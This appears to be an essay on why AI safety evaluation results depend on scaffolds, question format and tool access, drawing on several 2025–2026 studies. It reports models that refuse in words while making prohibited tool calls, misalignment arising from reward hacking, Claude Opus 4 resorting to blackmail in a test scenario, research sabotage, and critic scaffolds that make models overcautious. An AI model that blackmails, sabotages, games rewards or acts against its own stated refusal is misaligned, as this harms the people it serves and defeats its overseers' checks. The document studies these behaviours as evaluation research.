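Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2), in the versions available in February 2026. The scaffolds worked as follows:

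- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting for up to five rounds. It could use a calculator, search the text of the question or write notes.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a critic, which is the same model with another prompt. The critic checks the first answer for problems such as bias and factual errors, and the model may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the results.

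Four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share counted as safe was 75.9 percent with no scaffold, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

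Gringras decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 2 points as negligible. The 90 percent confidence intervals were −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic, so both lie entirely within that margin. This is better evidence of a negligible effect than a result that is not statistically significant, which may only mean that the experiment was too small.

That evidence is about averages, however. When each benchmark is considered separately, only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the same standard. Map-reduce lowered scores on common misconceptions from 83.5 to 64.2 percent but raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. It seemed to have almost no effect on sycophancy until Gringras looked at each model separately. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini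 model was mistakenly used for those questions.

| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

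Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Opus fell from first place to third. The average changed by only 0.4 points, so a prediction based on it would have been badly wrong for both models.

The way the models split the questions may explain part of this. Users in the sycophancy benchmark describe themselves before they ask for an opinion. Opus mentioned their politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for about half of the items, and Llama for about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7 percent of the time when its sub-questions included such details and 46.0 percent when they did not, and Llama showed a similar gap. These are only correlations, since the items whose sub-questions included such details may differ from the rest in other ways.

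### A changed score or a changed model

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options partway through. When Gringras logged 150 runs, the options appeared in half of the inputs to the step that splits the question, but in almost none of the inputs to the calls that answered the parts. The last call received the options again and had to match the partial answers to them. The lower scores might therefore reflect difficulty matching answers to options rather than greater bias or credulity.

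To test this, Gringras restored the options to every call, on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Opus answered 189 of them safely without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce once the options were restored, so it recovered (186 − 157)/(189 − 157) = 91 percent of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66 percent, Mistral 63 percent, GPT-5.2 40 percent and Llama none. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options in each call, so the experiment changed slightly more than the format.

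A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. It included two sets of questions unrelated to safety.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

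Apart from the questions about AI, changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57.1 percent to Opus's 42.1, but Opus led 75.0 to 60.0 in the open-ended version. By contrast, sending the full question to three calls and combining their answers made almost no difference. With multiple choice, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right either way.

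Scores on bias and misconceptions were higher with open-ended questions but lower with map-reduce, so these results don't fully explain the loss under map-reduce. The loss may occur only when some calls work without the answer options and another call then has to choose one.

The gap between formats has at least two possible causes, with different consequences for the behavioral view. The first is scoring, since a program reads the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version but another language model judges the open-ended answers. If that judge is lenient, the models may have behaved the same way in both formats. The second is that a model may really agree with users more often when the agreeable answer is listed as an option. In that case its disposition differs between the formats, and a strict behaviorist would say there is no further fact about how sycophantic it really is.

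Gringras attributes the gap to measurement, not to differences in "latent safety". A behaviorist need not believe in such a hidden quantity to accept that a multiple-choice score may be poor evidence of how a chatbot treats people who ask for its opinion, since they rarely supply lettered answers. Behaviorists therefore need to specify the question format in their claims, along with the build and the type of request.

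A score can also fall because a system has become more cautious. Some passages in the bias benchmark identify who did something, while others don't give enough information to tell, and the correct answer is to say so. With the critic, accuracy on the clear passages fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent, while accuracy on the unclear ones rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. Declining to name a person whom the passage identifies is a mistake, but it doesn't clearly show prejudice.

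The wording of the scaffold's prompts seems to matter more here than the number of calls. In a follow-up, Gringras used chains of four calls and changed only the instructions. Strong warnings about bias lowered all six models' scores on the bias benchmark by between 2 and 22 points, while mild instructions changed them by less than 4. Strong warnings about misconceptions raised all six models' scores on the misconceptions benchmark, by up to 19 points.

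Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the study's software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding it from the results reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. A more serious limitation is that the scaffolds were simple and the tasks were quiz questions, so the small average effects are weak evidence about agents that can send emails or delete files. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. Gringras reports that Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 embodied tasks, which involve acting in a physical or simulated environment, and found that an agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

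### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can say one thing and do another. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared plain chatbots with models that could use tools, and found cases in which models wrote refusals but also made prohibited tool calls. A tester who read only the text would have counted these as refusals.

The paper distinguishes unsafe advice, attempted actions that the system blocks, and actions that take effect. If a permission check stops a model from deleting a customer's records, "this product does not delete records" is still true, but "this model does not try to delete records" is false. A customer may care only about what the product does, but the developer also has reason to care about the attempt, because the next product to use the model may lack that check.

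Training can leave a similar gap between a model's behavior in chat and in agent tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became misaligned in unrelated tests after learning reward hacking on programming tasks. According to Gringras, they also found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this misalignment when the models moved from chat to agent tasks.

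In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the link between cheating and misalignment with open models, since Anthropic's weights and training methods are private. They taught models about the available cheats through prompts or through about 70,000 invented documents, then trained them on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model had a misalignment rate of 2.5 percent on questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment and 65 percent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. A version trained with no way to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not account for the whole 65 percent. A tester who used only the questions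 would have greatly underestimated the model's misalignment.

Anthropic found a simpler reason for such a gap in its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agent tasks such as the blackmail scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the system was given a name other than Claude.

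Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap in Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22 percent of runs across three tests:

- Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in scenarios like the tests reduced the rate only to 15 percent.
- Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens to about 1 percent.
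- A set of 3 million tokens worked as well as the larger set, although it contained only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

The last result is a problem for the view that each configuration has its own alignment. Conversations without tools changed what the model did when it had tools and nobody had asked for its advice. Something carried over from one setting to the other, and a functionalist would look for it in the model's internal states. The content of the conversations also mattered, since the rate rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

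A model can also do well in one setting because its developers trained it on that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deliberate search for failures in other simulated workplaces still found them in models from several developers.

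Varied training helps tendencies carry over from conversations to agent settings. Adding tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to conversational safety training made agent behavior improve slightly faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

### Sixty configurations

If alignment is a property of deployed systems, every claim about it needs evidence about a particular system, and each deployment option multiplies the number of systems. A model that runs in five number formats, with four scaffolds and three system prompts, has 60 configurations. Compressing the cache would add more, and it can remove refusals without changing the weights.

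A tester who wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails on at most 1 percent of requests needs about 300 tests without a failure. Testing 60 systems this way takes about 18,000 tests. Each of the 60 conclusions still has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so up to three could be wrong on average. To be 95 percent confident in all of them together, the tester can allow each a chance of error of 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This takes ln(0.05/60)/ln(0.99) ≈ 706 tests without a failure per system, or about 42,000 in total. The tester has to repeat them when the developer updates the model.

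Testing one standard configuration and then changing one part at a time would take 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 configurations instead of 60. This shortcut is safe only if each part has the same effect regardless of the others, and there are already counterexamples. Map-reduce made one model more sycophantic and another less, and a safety instruction that protected refusals in one model with a compressed cache reduced them in another. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested the same add-on with ten combinations of model and surrounding software. With the add-on, all ten completed more authorized work, but only eight blocked hidden harm at least as well as before.

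Another way to save effort is to draw test requests at random from all the configurations in use, in proportion to their traffic. Then 300 tests without a failure are enough to show the overall failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But a configuration that handles 0.5 percent of the traffic could fail every time without pushing the overall rate above that limit, so the hospital or bank using it would learn nothing useful from the average.

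A claim limited to one configuration has to specify many details. In one of the configurations Gringras tested, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion on 32.2 percent of 500 multiple-choice questions. A claim based on that result would have to specify the February 2026 version of the model, temperature 0, a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, a map-reduce scaffold whose calls see only their own sub-questions, and the use of a program to read the answers. It would also have to identify the scaffold's prompts, since the study can't separate their effect from that of the architecture.

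Shorter descriptions, such as "DeepSeek with map-reduce", leave out details that matter. In a small comparison on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points. The version in LangChain, a widely used programming toolkit, includes the original question in every call, and it lowered the score by 4 points. The host can also affect the score, because the study counted answers its scoring program could not read as unsafe. The program could not read 3.0 percent of Gemini's multiple-choice answers through a service called OpenRouter, compared with 0.6 percent through Google's Vertex AI.

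A claim this precise is easy to check but hard to use. It doesn't cover what Opus will do in another scaffold, after an update, or in the hands of someone who has stolen the weights. It also gives researchers no generalizations, just as economists would have none if they needed a separate theory for each form of money. The advice experiment suggests that such generalizations exist, since a few million tokens of conversation changed behavior in settings that never came up in those conversations.

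Overall scores, by contrast, are too general. Gringras estimated how reliably a single safety score would rank models across different benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, but the data were compatible with values from 0 to 0.88. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5 percent. But the scaffold figure averages over the models, so opposite changes, such as those in Opus and Llama, largely cancel out.

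Developers could instead state a claim for a range of configurations and list its assumptions, for example that every call includes the full request and that the cache uses 16-bit numbers. A company building a product on the model would check those assumptions and test whatever falls outside them. As with analyzing a car part separately from any car, the weakness is that the developer has to guess which assumptions will matter. Someone testing Opus without a scaffold would have had little reason to specify that every call must include the answer options.
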